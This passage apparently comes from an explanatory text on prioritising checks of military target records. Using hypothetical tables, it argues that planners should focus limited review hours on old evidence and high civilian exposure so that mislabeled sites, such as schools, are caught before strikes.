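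Commanders planning a surprise attack may have to hit many sites at once, which is a good reason not to postpone the whole list, but they can still check the riskiest records beforehand or leave a few sites for later. Deciding which records are risky is harder. If planners sort targets by the number of civilians recorded nearby, a school mislabeled in the database as a naval building will look safe and get little attention. Planners need a warning sign that does not depend on the label being right.

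### Spending a fixed review budget

The age of the evidence is one such sign. Suppose older records are more often wrong, and a staff has 200 hours to review 1,000 targets.

| Age of latest evidence | Records | Share wrong | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| One to five years | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Over five years | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.85% | 28.5 |

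In a hypothetical case, an hour's review with a new image and an outside source catches 80% of wrong records, and a 12-minute review catches 30%. The staff could divide its time in several ways.

| Use of 200 hours | Wrong records found | Wrong records left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes on every record | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| An hour each on 200 records chosen at random | 4.6 | 23.9 |
| An hour each on the 200 oldest | 16 | 12.5 |

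Under these assumptions, concentrating on the oldest records finds nearly twice as many errors as treating all records equally, with no extra staff. Equal treatment would do better if a 12-minute review caught more than 56% of errors. It would also do better if a record's age were unrelated to its accuracy, because an hour on each of the 200 oldest would then find only 4.6 wrong records.

Planners should not choose which target records to check first by age alone, because some errors would kill many more people than others. An isolated radar post with a 10% chance of being wrongly listed and two people inside puts 0.2 civilians at risk on average. A building in a town with a 2% chance of error and 150 people inside puts three at risk, so it should be checked first even if its record is newer. Planners should take the population figures from a census or a public map, since the target record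 may be wrong about who is there.

The staff should also check some newer records chosen at random. If it set aside 20 of the 200 hours for this, it would find about 1.6 fewer errors among the oldest records, and the 20 random checks would usually find nothing. But by doing this every week, it would check about 1,000 newer records in a year, enough to tell whether 1% of them were wrong, as assumed, or 3%.
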